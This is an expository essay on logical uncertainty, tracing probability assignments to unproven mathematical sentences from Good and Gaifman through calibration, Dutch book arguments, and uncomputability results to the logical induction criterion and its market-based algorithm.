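# Logical induction and formal calibration criteria for beliefs about undecided sentences

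## Why probability theory has trouble with unproven mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that more computation or proof could reduce, without any new observation of the world. A mathematician who thinks a conjecture is probably true has this kind of uncertainty, and so does a programmer guessing what a long computation will print. Logic already determines the answer, but they haven't worked it out. Since at least 1950, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to say what makes a probability for such a claim a good one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the most developed proposal, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as new theorems come in. The subject matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend,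 because some proposed ways of training or checking AI systems depend on unproven mathematical claims.

The digits of π are the standard example. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking for the 10^100th digit and expects most people to give each of the ten possible answers a probability of about 1/10. Nobody can look the digit up, because the record computation reached only 314 trillion digits (about 3 × 10^14) after one server had run for 110 days, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*. Yet the digit is not random, and a definite procedure would determine it. The 10% estimate rests on the digits people have computed, which show no usable pattern, and on the lack of any quick way to guess the rest. It does not rest on a theorem about frequencies, since nobody had proved, when Yuan wrote, that all ten digits appear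 equally often in π. With only this evidence, a 95% probability for a 7 would be hard to justify.

The standard axioms of probability rule the 10% out all the same. One of their consequences is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B holds in every case where A does. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", which Garrabrant and colleagues use, and suppose that φ is true. Then:

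1. Arithmetic proves φ, so it also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ".
2. Hence P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ), and since P(1 + 1 = 2) is 1, P(φ) is 1 as well.

If φ is false, the same two lines applied to "not φ" make P(φ) equal to 0. So P(φ) must be either 0 or 1, and only someone who has done the computation can tell which. Anyone who obeys the axioms must immediately give probability 1 to every logical consequence of what they are already sure of, however long the shortest proof is. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

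Probability theory can handle uncertainty about unobserved events, but it has trouble with uncertainty that reasoning alone could resolve. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose program is public. A person may be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see, and then only looking at the coin will help. Or they may know the program and the input but still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They could work that out by thinking. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after an observation, applies to the coin toss. It cannot revise the probability that the digit is even, because the axioms of probability already require that probability to be 0 or 1.

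The British statistician Good discussed this problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). Good found it natural, at least for betting, to assign a probability near 1/10 to the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7, but conceded that the book's own theory requires rejecting that judgment. The millionth decimal is now known to be 1, so under the axioms the correct probability was zero even in 1950. Good proposed changing one axiom so that equivalent propositions must have equal probabilities only "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. Beliefs that contain a hidden contradiction then become unreasonable only when someone finds it. Good did not think the matter was purely academic, since chess players and applied mathematicians often take a theorem for granted because it is very likely. For instance, they may assume that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because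 the last three terms are close together.

In a 1967 paper, the statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the bet was worth. In another paper that year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed, in much the same spirit as Good, that a logical truth need get probability 1 only once the person knows it to be one. Such repairs permit the 10%, but they also permit 90% as long as nobody has shown the person a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms until a proof is found leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime, which is what people wanted to know.

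### What a theory can settle

The problem is worse for some sentences than for others. A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms that some program can list, together with everything that follows from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is decidable if Γ proves or refutes it, however long the proof. "The 10^100th digit of π is a 7" is decidable in PA, because a finite computation settles it and PA can prove the result of any finite computation, even one too long for any existing machine to finish.

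A sentence is independent of Γ if Γ neither proves nor refutes it. For example, "PA is consistent" is independent of PA. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. PA also cannot refute its own consistency if what it proves about computations is true.

A sentence is "undecided" when nobody has yet found a proof or a refutation of it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, was undecided until 20 November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that day, found with the AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Until a proof appears, an undecided sentence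 may turn out to be decidable or independent, and often nobody can say which. The answer also depends on Γ. Lean's foundations are far stronger than PA, so a proof in Lean does not by itself show that PA can prove the same sentence.

Yuan points out that someone who is certain of PA's axioms and obeys the laws of probability can still be unsure whether PA is consistent, because the consistency sentence is true in some structures that satisfy the axioms and false in others. The same person cannot be unsure about a digit of π. So probability theory allows doubt about sentences that deduction from the axioms could never settle, but not about sentences that it would settle. This is nearly the reverse of what a reasoner with limited computing time needs.

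Logicians also sort sentences by the kind of search that would test them. A Π1 ("pi-one") sentence states that every whole number passes some check that a computer can finish. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. A single number that fails the check refutes the sentence, but checking finitely many numbers isn't enough to prove it. A Σ1 ("sigma-one") sentence states that at least one number passes such a check. For example, "this program eventually halts" means that the program stops after some number of steps, and running it for that many steps proves the sentence.

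Π2 sentences combine the two forms and have the form "for every m there is an n such that some checkable fact holds of the pair." "There are infinitely many twin primes" (primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13) is Π2, since it means that for every m there is such a pair above m. A search can neither prove nor refute this. Finding a pair above a million covers every m up to a million but not all larger m, and a long stretch without pairs may end later.

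If a Π1 sentence is independent of PA, it must be true. If it were false, some number would be a counterexample, and PA could verify the counterexample and so refute the sentence. "PA is consistent" is a Π1 sentence, because it says that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. A Π2 sentence that is independent of PA, by contrast, can be either true or false.

### Calibration

If the axioms don't determine what probability to give an undecided sentence, we might judge a reasoner's probabilities by their track record instead. Garrabrant and colleagues list calibration among the properties they expect of good reasoning about logic, meaning that about a proportion p of the claims to which a reasoner gives probability p should be true. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance on each of ten days is calibrated if it rains on seven of them, but badly overconfident if it rains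 on only three. The same check works on mathematics once the answers are known, so if someone gives 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for a thousand different values of n, the claim should be true for about a hundred of them.

Ten forecasts are a weak test of calibration. Even if the chance of rain is exactly 70% each day and the days are independent, it will rain on exactly seven of the ten days only about 27% of the time. This is one reason theorems about calibration tend to concern long sequences.

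Calibration is also easy to game, even over a long record. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning, without knowing anything about that day's weather. Gaming it is even easier in mathematics. Someone can write down ten sentences, five true ones like 2 + 2 = 4 and five false ones like 2 + 2 = 5, and be perfectly calibrated by giving each one 50%.

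A forecaster can also hide poor calibration by adding easy forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on seven days, and it rains on only four of them, or 57%. The forecaster then adds three certainties, such as "the sun will rise tomorrow", and labels those 70% as well. The record is now seven out of ten, which matches the 70% label, because the rain forecasts were too high, the other three were too low, and the errors cancel. A judge can catch this only by checking the rain forecasts separately, so a calibration standard needs a rule for which parts of the record must be calibrated on their own.

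Calibration also cannot be a property of a single forecast, because the frequency of truth in a set of one is either 0 or 1, and no probability in between can match it. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the *New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. The proof is correct, but that does not make 98% the right number, since a forecast of 60% would also have favored the correct answer. To assess Maynard's figure, one would need other claims to which he had given about the same probability, and some reason to think them comparable.

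The probability assigned to a statement can depend heavily on which cases it is compared with. Yuan mentions the usual guess for whether a very large number N is prime, which is a probability of about 1/ln N before any test for divisors. For an N near 10^100, that is roughly 0.43%. If N ends in a 3, one can compare it with only the odd numbers of its size, and the figure doubles to 0.87%. Among numbers of that size that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, it is about 1.6%. N itself is either prime or not, and each figure is calibrated over its own collection of numbers, so calibration is no reason to prefer one figure to another. A good reason to prefer the narrower collections is that they use more of what the reasoner knows.

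### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of the probability axioms is based on betting, and it too requires omniscience. It treats a probability as a price, so someone who gives a sentence 50% will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The philosopher Alan Hajek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small example, in which an agent assigns 51% to a sentence S and 51% to its negation. A bookie sells the agent a $1 ticket on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not S is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this kind of reasoning in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the axioms.

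Suppose a reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents, and the bookie has already computed the digit. If it is not a 7, the bookie sells the reasoner a ticket and keeps the 10 cents. If it is, the bookie buys a ticket for 10 cents and collects a dollar. The reasoner's loss counts as guaranteed in the sense the Dutch book argument requires, because the digit could not consistently have been different. A bookie who had peeked at a tossed coin would also win money, but that would not be a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way and the reasoner would then have won the same bets. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner would have to know every logical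 fact to be safe from all such bookies.

A more modest axiom does not remove the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual version gives probability 1 only to tautologies, the sentences that are true on every line of a truth table, though some authors extend it to all logical truths. But a truth table for 300 simple claims has 2^300 lines, more than 10^90. A reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on the web forum LessWrong, gives a short proof that the difficulty extends to betting. Take n statements, each a conjunction of three simple claims or their negations, and offer a ticket on each that costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if the statement is true. Someone who buys all n tickets spends $n and makes a profit if even one statement is true. The profit is therefore guaranteed exactly when the statements together cover every possible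 case. Checking that is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. So even in the simplest part of logic, a reasoner with limited time cannot always tell whether a set of bets is a trap.

Some philosophers accept all this and keep logical omniscience as the standard for an ideally rational person. That position is consistent, but it gives no guidance to someone who has to assign a probability to a conjecture in limited time. The obvious substitutes are too weak by themselves. A person who assigns 50% to every sentence on a list is calibrated if half the sentences are true. Requiring only that beliefs become consistent after unlimited thought allows a reasoner, until a program finishes, to be 100% sure that it will output 0 and also 100% sure that it will output 1. Hacking and Eells both suggested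 weakening the Dutch book test, and Garrabrant and colleagues do so by limiting the bookie to betting strategies that a reasonably fast program could produce. A useful standard has to be one that a reasoner with limited time could meet, and it still has to favor 10% over 90% as the probability that a distant digit of π has a particular value.

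## Coherent probabilities on sentences and why they cannot be computed

One response to logical omniscience is to accept it and describe the probabilities a reasoner would have after thinking forever. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, gave the standard description. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already defined probabilities on sentences, but in a language with no way to express "for all" or "there is", as Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, point out. Gaifman allowed a full formal language, such as that of arithmetic. Let P be a function that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. In the form that Garrabrant and colleagues use, P is coherent with a theory Γ if it meets three conditions:

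1. If Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If Γ refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
3. If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The condition on refutable sentences follows from the other two. φ and "not φ" exclude each other and Γ proves that one of them holds, so their probabilities add up to 1. If Γ refutes φ, then "not φ" has probability 1 and φ has probability 0.

Gaifman showed that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of completions of Γ. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that contains everything Γ proves and, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. P(φ) is the total weight of the completions that contain φ. For example, a reasoner who gives 70% to "PA is consistent" has put 70% of the weight on completions that contain this sentence.

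Any weighting of the completions clearly gives a coherent P. Going from P back to a weighting takes more work, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give a short proof:

1. Let the set of completions containing φ have weight P(φ). If Γ proves two sentences equivalent, they pick out the same set, and coherence gives them the same probability, so the weights never clash.
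2. When two of these sets don't overlap, Γ proves that their sentences exclude each other, so the weights add.
3. The weights must also behave well for infinite sequences. Take a sequence of sets, each inside the one before, with no completion common to all of them. By the compactness theorem of logic, finitely many of the corresponding sentences already contradict Γ. From that point on the sets are empty and have weight 0.
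4. A standard theorem of measure theory then extends the weights to every set that one can build from these by countably many steps.

### The Gaifman condition

These conditions allow P to be certain of every instance of a general claim while doubting the claim itself. The instances of "PA is consistent" are the sentences "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction", one for each number n. If PA is consistent, it proves each instance by a finite check, so a coherent P must give probability 1 to every instance and to every finite conjunction of them. P may still give the general claim 70%, or even 0, because PA does not prove it. Some completions of PA contain all the instances along with the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction". Such a completion is still consistent, because a proof has finite length and cannot use all the instances at once.

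The Gaifman condition closes the gap. It requires that

P(for all n, A(n)) = lim P(A(0) and A(1) and … and A(N)) as N goes to infinity.

Confirming instance after instance should lead us to believe the general claim. That claim implies its instances, so its probability after N successful checks is P(for all n, A(n)) divided by the probability that the first N instances all hold. Suppose the general claim starts at 20%. Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards 20% as N grows, so the ratio rises towards 1. Without the condition, the denominator could level off at 50%, and no number of confirmed instances would lift the general claim above 40%.

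A general claim that starts with probability 0 stays there whatever the evidence. Gaifman and Snir regard giving probability 0 to a consistent sentence as a kind of dogmatism. They also prove a much broader convergence result, which assumes that the evidence eventually distinguishes any two possible worlds. The probability of every hypothesis, given the evidence so far, then tends to 1 in worlds where the hypothesis is true and to 0 in worlds where it is false, except in a set of worlds to which P itself gives probability 0. They call such answers "inner" because the reasoner's own starting probabilities determine which worlds count as negligible.

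*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) extends the condition to higher-order logic, where "for all" can range over functions as well as numbers. There, the probability that two functions are equal must match the lowest probability, across all finite sets of named inputs, that they agree on the whole set. Hutter and colleagues list the properties they want in a prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner holds before any evidence. For instance, the prior should be consistent with what the reasoner knows, and evidence should be able to confirm a general hypothesis. They prove that priors with all the listed properties exist.

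### Why coherence does not test calibration

A coherent P assigns exactly 1 or 0 to every decidable sentence, such as a claim about a particular digit of π. If Γ proves only truths, these probabilities are all correct, but they give no information about how far to trust a probability of 70%, because no decidable sentence receives one.

Coherence allows probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only on independent sentences, and an independent sentence φ can have any probability p from 0 to 1. At least one completion contains φ and at least one contains "not φ", so giving weight p to one of the first kind and 1 − p to one of the second produces a coherent P with P(φ) = p. Coherence does link independent sentences to each other, for example by forbidding P(φ) to exceed P(ψ) when Γ proves that φ implies ψ. But Γ proves neither φ nor "not φ", so proofs from Γ never supply an outcome to compare with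 p.

### The price of the Gaifman condition

From 1956 on, the philosopher Hilary Putnam required a formal theory of how evidence supports hypotheses to have probabilities that a machine could use and a language rich enough for science. Mercier and colleagues show that these requirements conflict badly.

Gaifman and Snir's framework uses a language of arithmetic plus some empirical symbols. For instance, the sentence H(13) might mean that the thirteenth toss of a coin came up heads. The empirical facts vary between possible worlds, but the numbers are the ordinary whole numbers in every world. A sentence of pure arithmetic is therefore true in all worlds or in none, so its probability must be 1 or 0.

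No formula of arithmetic can define such a P. To define P, a formula would have to pick out, for every sentence and every degree of accuracy, a fraction that close to the sentence's probability. (Sentences enter arithmetic through code numbers.) Formulas can define every computable function and many functions that no program computes, so this is a much worse failure than being uncomputable. The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth:

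1. Suppose a formula defines P. Then arithmetic can express "the sentence with code number x has probability 1". For sentences of pure arithmetic, this amounts to "x is true".
2. By a construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence λ of arithmetic that is equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".
3. If λ is true, its probability is 1, which makes λ false. If λ is false, its probability is 0, which makes λ true. Either way there is a contradiction, so no formula defines P.

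Gaifman and Snir briefly acknowledge this. To get around it, they count P as definable when its values on simple empirical sentences are definable, since those values fix all the others. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability p, a particular run of k heads and l tails has probability p^k(1 − p)^l, which a program can calculate if it can calculate p. Even under this looser definition, they find that a prior must be more complex to avoid dogmatism about a wider class of sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part of P now covers only sentences with no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers. This objection is decisive for logical uncertainty, because a claim about a digit of π is pure arithmetic.

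One might hope to escape by no longer insisting that every world contain only the ordinary numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that this is not enough. Fixing the numbers implies the Gaifman condition, and the Gaifman condition causes the trouble even without fixed numbers. If P is coherent with PA and satisfies the condition, then every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has 0:

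1. PA settles every fact that a finite computation can check, so P agrees with the truth on these.
2. If a Π1 sentence is true, all its instances have probability 1, and so do their finite conjunctions. By the Gaifman condition, the sentence has probability 1. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, and so does the sentence.
3. The same reasoning works for "there is" claims, which are negations of "for all" claims, and then for Π2 sentences and so on up, one quantifier at a time.

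So a reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition must already give the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1 or 0, and cannot give it 90%. The same is true of arithmetic sentences that PA can't decide. The condition was meant to let a reasoner learn generalisations from instances, but in pure arithmetic checking instances cannot change any of the reasoner's probabilities.

### Coherence without the Gaifman condition

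Mercier and colleagues then drop the condition and require only coherence with what PA proves. This helps somewhat, because a program can now approach some coherent probabilities in the limit, meaning that for each sentence it prints an endless series of estimates that converge to the right value.

The construction goes through all the sentences in a fixed order. It adds each one to PA unless PA and the earlier additions refute it, in which case it adds the negation. No program can always determine whether a refutation exists, but a program can treat each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation, then revise its choices. Each choice changes only finitely often. The result is a single completion, which gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, but a weighted average of several completions can give probabilities in between. For example, if one completion starts from PA plus "PA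 is consistent" and another from PA plus the negation of that sentence, weights of 70% and 30% give the consistency of PA a probability of 70%.

An actually computable coherent P would need a program that finds each probability to any accuracy requested. None exists, because it would allow the following procedure:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic. The probabilities of the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. Calculate both more and more accurately until one is certain to be above 0, and keep that one.
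2. Take the next sentence. Keep either it or its negation, whichever the calculation first shows to have a positive probability jointly with everything kept so far. Continue in this way forever.
3. The kept sentences never contradict PA, since a contradictory set would have probability 0. The procedure therefore lists a complete consistent extension of PA, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do that.

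The proof also excludes a program that gives only better and better lower bounds on the probabilities, or only upper bounds.

Mercier and colleagues consider convergence in the limit nearly worthless because at no finite step can one tell how close the program's estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They contrast this with statistics, where researchers rely on limit theorems only when they also know something about how fast the error shrinks. The criticism is fair if convergence is all one knows, but it leaves open whether the estimates could satisfy some useful condition on the way to the limit.

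Computable probability estimates cannot have every desirable property, even in the limit. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, and if it is true, we would naturally want a reasoner who checks more and more even numbers to approach certainty in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) presents a theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at one of the institute's workshops in 2013. If computable estimates converge to 1 on every true Π1 sentence, and the limit has some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

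If the limit is fully coherent, a self-referential sentence is enough to prove this. Gödel's construction gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "for every m there is an n > m with P_n(ψ) < 1%", where P_n(ψ) is the program's estimate for ψ at step n. The quoted statement is Π2 because a computer can check any single estimate.

1. Suppose ψ is false. Then from some step m on, every estimate for ψ is at least 1%. That fact is itself a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1. But it implies "not ψ", so by coherence the probability of ψ tends to 0. Estimates that stay at or above 1% cannot do that.
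2. So ψ is true. Its estimates therefore drop below 1% infinitely often, and since they converge, their limit is at most 1%.

The theorem holds for any positive threshold, not just 1%. It gives no reason to think that the twin prime conjecture, which is also Π2, will get a low probability, since ψ is built to defeat one particular program. But it does show that a computable reasoner that learns all the true Π1 sentences from their instances will disbelieve some true Π2 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski as showing that the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation. They therefore require coherence in the limit but not the Gaifman condition.

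### Attempts to relax coherence

The remaining option is to let the probabilities be incoherent at every finite stage and limit how incoherent they may be. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines its target probabilities using a process that draws sentences at random, with longer ones less likely, and adds each to a growing theory unless it contradicts what is already there. P(φ) is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. Every sentence consistent with the axioms has a positive probability, because the process might draw it first. No program can run the process exactly because, as *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes, looking for contradictions would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. A computable version has to stop looking for contradictions after a while.

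According to *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), Demski requires that, at stage n, every theorem with a proof of length n or less have probability 1. A theorem's probability can still be anything until n reaches the length of its shortest proof, which is the same gap left by requiring consistency only after unlimited thought.

Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, and restricted the set of sentences instead. The probabilities have to obey the axioms only within a limited set of sentences, and only as far as the reasoner can deduce. Someone who knows that a digit of π has exactly one value, but cannot compute it, must give the ten possible answers probabilities that add up to 1. Giving each answer 10% satisfies this, and so does giving 91% to 7 and 1% to each of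 the others.

Such a reasoner also needs a rule for changing its probabilities when a new proof arrives. The obvious rule is to condition on the proved sentence, as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains how someone can exploit this by maliciously choosing which proofs to present. Suppose a reasoner gives 50% to A and, independently, 50% to B. A proof that A implies B rules out "A and not B", which had 25%. A now has 25 of the remaining 75 points, or one third. After ten such proofs, each with a different independent consequence, A is down to 1/1,025, although the only evidence against it is that it has consequences. Proofs that many other sentences imply A raise its probability in the same way. Sometimes it is reasonable to doubt a sentence because of what it implies. The axiom of choice, a basic principle of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox,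 which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning this can reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. But a reasoner is unreliable if its beliefs depend on the order in which someone else picks theorems.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that avoids the problem. It again draws sentences at random, and an undecided sentence's probability never falls below its chance of being drawn next. No order of proofs can push the probability below that lower bound or above a matching upper bound, and the probabilities converge. However, nearly all the lower bounds are tiny, because the chances of drawing infinitely many different sentences cannot add up to more than 1.

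Inductive coherence tries to make a reasoner notice patterns before it has proofs. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues consider sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … that are efficiently computable, which means that a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n. The proofs may be vastly longer than the sentences. If M_n(φ) is the probability of φ at stage n, then M is inductively coherent when:

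1. M_n of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
2. M_n(φ_n) converges whenever each φ_n provably implies φ_(n+1).
3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1 whenever exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is provably true for each n.

Inductive coherence differs from coherence in the limit in that the sentences can change with the stage. Take an efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ_n whose proofs grow so fast that the proof of φ_n is too long to find by stage n. Exactly one sentence in the triple φ_n, "0 = 1", "0 = 1" is true, so the sum condition forces M_n(φ_n) to tend to 1, even though the proofs have not yet been found. By similar arguments, provably equivalent sentences must get nearly equal probabilities, and if a program f can return 0, return 1 or run forever, the probabilities of "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" must eventually add up to no more than about 1, even before anyone runs f(n).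 A single sentence repeated forever is also an efficiently computable sequence, so inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit.

However, inductive coherence does not constrain the probabilities at any particular stage. All three conditions concern limits, so replacing M's probabilities at the first million stages with random numbers would leave it inductively coherent.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a computable M of this kind exists. Their algorithm adapts Demski's prior by drawing random programs instead of random sentences, a change also described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. A single program can list infinitely many sentences, so one draw can add all the axioms of a theory like PA. At stage n the algorithm runs 2^n random programs for up to 2^n steps each, and accepts a program's claims unless it finds them inconsistent with those accepted earlier.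 M_n(φ) is the probability that φ is among the accepted claims. The method is impractically slow. At stage 5 it uses 32 programs of 32 random bits each, so an exact brute-force calculation would have to check 2^1,024 cases, or about 10^308.

Inductive coherence also does not guarantee a probability of 10% for a distant digit of π. It requires the probabilities of the ten possible digits to add up to nearly 1, which they can do whether 7 gets 10% or 91%. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to settle on 10%. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* gives a reason to expect that the program-drawing prior will not, because it does not learn from data in the way its design suggests. The argument is a proof sketch with an admitted gap. Another group that included Garrabrant had already found a computable method that does learn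 such frequencies, but when *Inductive Coherence* was written, it was still unclear how to combine that method with inductive coherence.

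## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookie, so Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard, the logical induction criterion. It covers only bookies who can work out each day's bets reasonably fast. These bookies may win some money, but their winnings must not grow without limit while their possible losses stay limited. Yuan describes this as a weak "no Dutch book" condition.

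Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example of where such a standard might help. Suppose a program has to decide whether to cooperate with another program whose source code it can read. It could search for a proof that the other will cooperate, but the search either finds a proof or doesn't. Before it finds one, the program may still need an estimate of how likely cooperation is, which a logical inductor would supply.

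### The market and its traders

A deductive process is a program that releases theorems day by day, where a "day" is one step of the calculation. D_n is the finite set of theorems released by the end of day n, and each day's set contains the one before. In the standard example, D_n holds every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, …, one for each day. P_n(φ), a fraction from 0 to 1, is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n. As in the Dutch book argument, it is also the price in dollars at which the reasoner must buy and sell $1 tickets on φ, here called shares. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Someone filling in the row for "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", with a long string of ones, may have to write 50% today and correct it after counting the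 ones.

A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still contain contradictions that take longer to find. The truth tables treat a sentence that begins with "for all" as a single unit, so a world can make "every number passes the check" true and "5 passes the check" false until the deductive process releases the theorem that connects them. A computer can test this weak form of consistency, at least for finitely many sentences at a time. D_n rules out more worlds as it grows, and if the process eventually covers everything that PA proves, the worlds that stay plausible on every day are exactly the completions of PA.

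A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and gives the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences. A negative number means selling. A trader may sell shares it doesn't own, but it then owes $1 per share if the sentence is true. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can output the formula for day n in time polynomial in n. One simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". If φ is 3 cents cheaper, it buys 0.03 shares of φ and sells 0.03 shares of "not not φ".

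The value of a trader's holdings depends on the world. Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of its negation at 5 cents and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. In a world where 1 + 1 = 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the holdings are worth $3, so the trader is 53 cents ahead. In a world where 1 + 1 is not 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader is $6.47 behind, and this loss counts until the deductive process rules out that world.

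A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The large gains need to appear in only some of those worlds. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

### Two trades that exploit a market

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. After day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in the worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2 its shares are worthless, so its net worth is −$4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents per share. It is $5 ahead after day 10 and $500 ahead after day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit.

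If the market raised the price to $1 on day 21, the trader's gains would stop at $10 and it would not exploit the market. The criterion therefore allows a market to be wrong about any one sentence for any finite time. The same reasoning applies to the bookie who has already computed a digit of π. A trader's program can contain the 87,653rd digit from the start, but the market only has to correct one set of prices to stop the losses. To keep winning, the trader would have to keep finding new facts that the market misprices, and do so in polynomial time.

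Traders can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Let φ and ψ be sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute, although it proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, which is $5 more than they cost. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

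The simplest such pair is "PA is consistent" and its negation. The criterion stops a market from pricing them at 20 and 30 cents forever, but this argument gives no reason to prefer 20 and 80 cents to 70 and 30.

### Why trades must be continuous in the prices

The formulas in a trading strategy may use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. A small change in prices therefore never causes a jump in the number of shares a trader buys or sells. Without this restriction, no prices could rule out a profit for some traders.

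A market is a program, so Gödel's construction gives a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1; if it is 50 cents, χ is false and the share is worthless. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise therefore makes at least 50 cents whatever the price.

A continuous trader cannot do this, because at some price between one where it buys and one where it sells, it must do neither. For example, it might buy a full share at 49 cents, less and less as the price rises towards 50, nothing at exactly 50, and sell a full share at 51. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices. They prove that if a new sentence of this kind comes up each day, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents,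 or 80 cents if the threshold is 80.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three parts, which they call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker takes a single trader's formula for the day and finds prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule for revising any list of trial prices. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the trial prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell.

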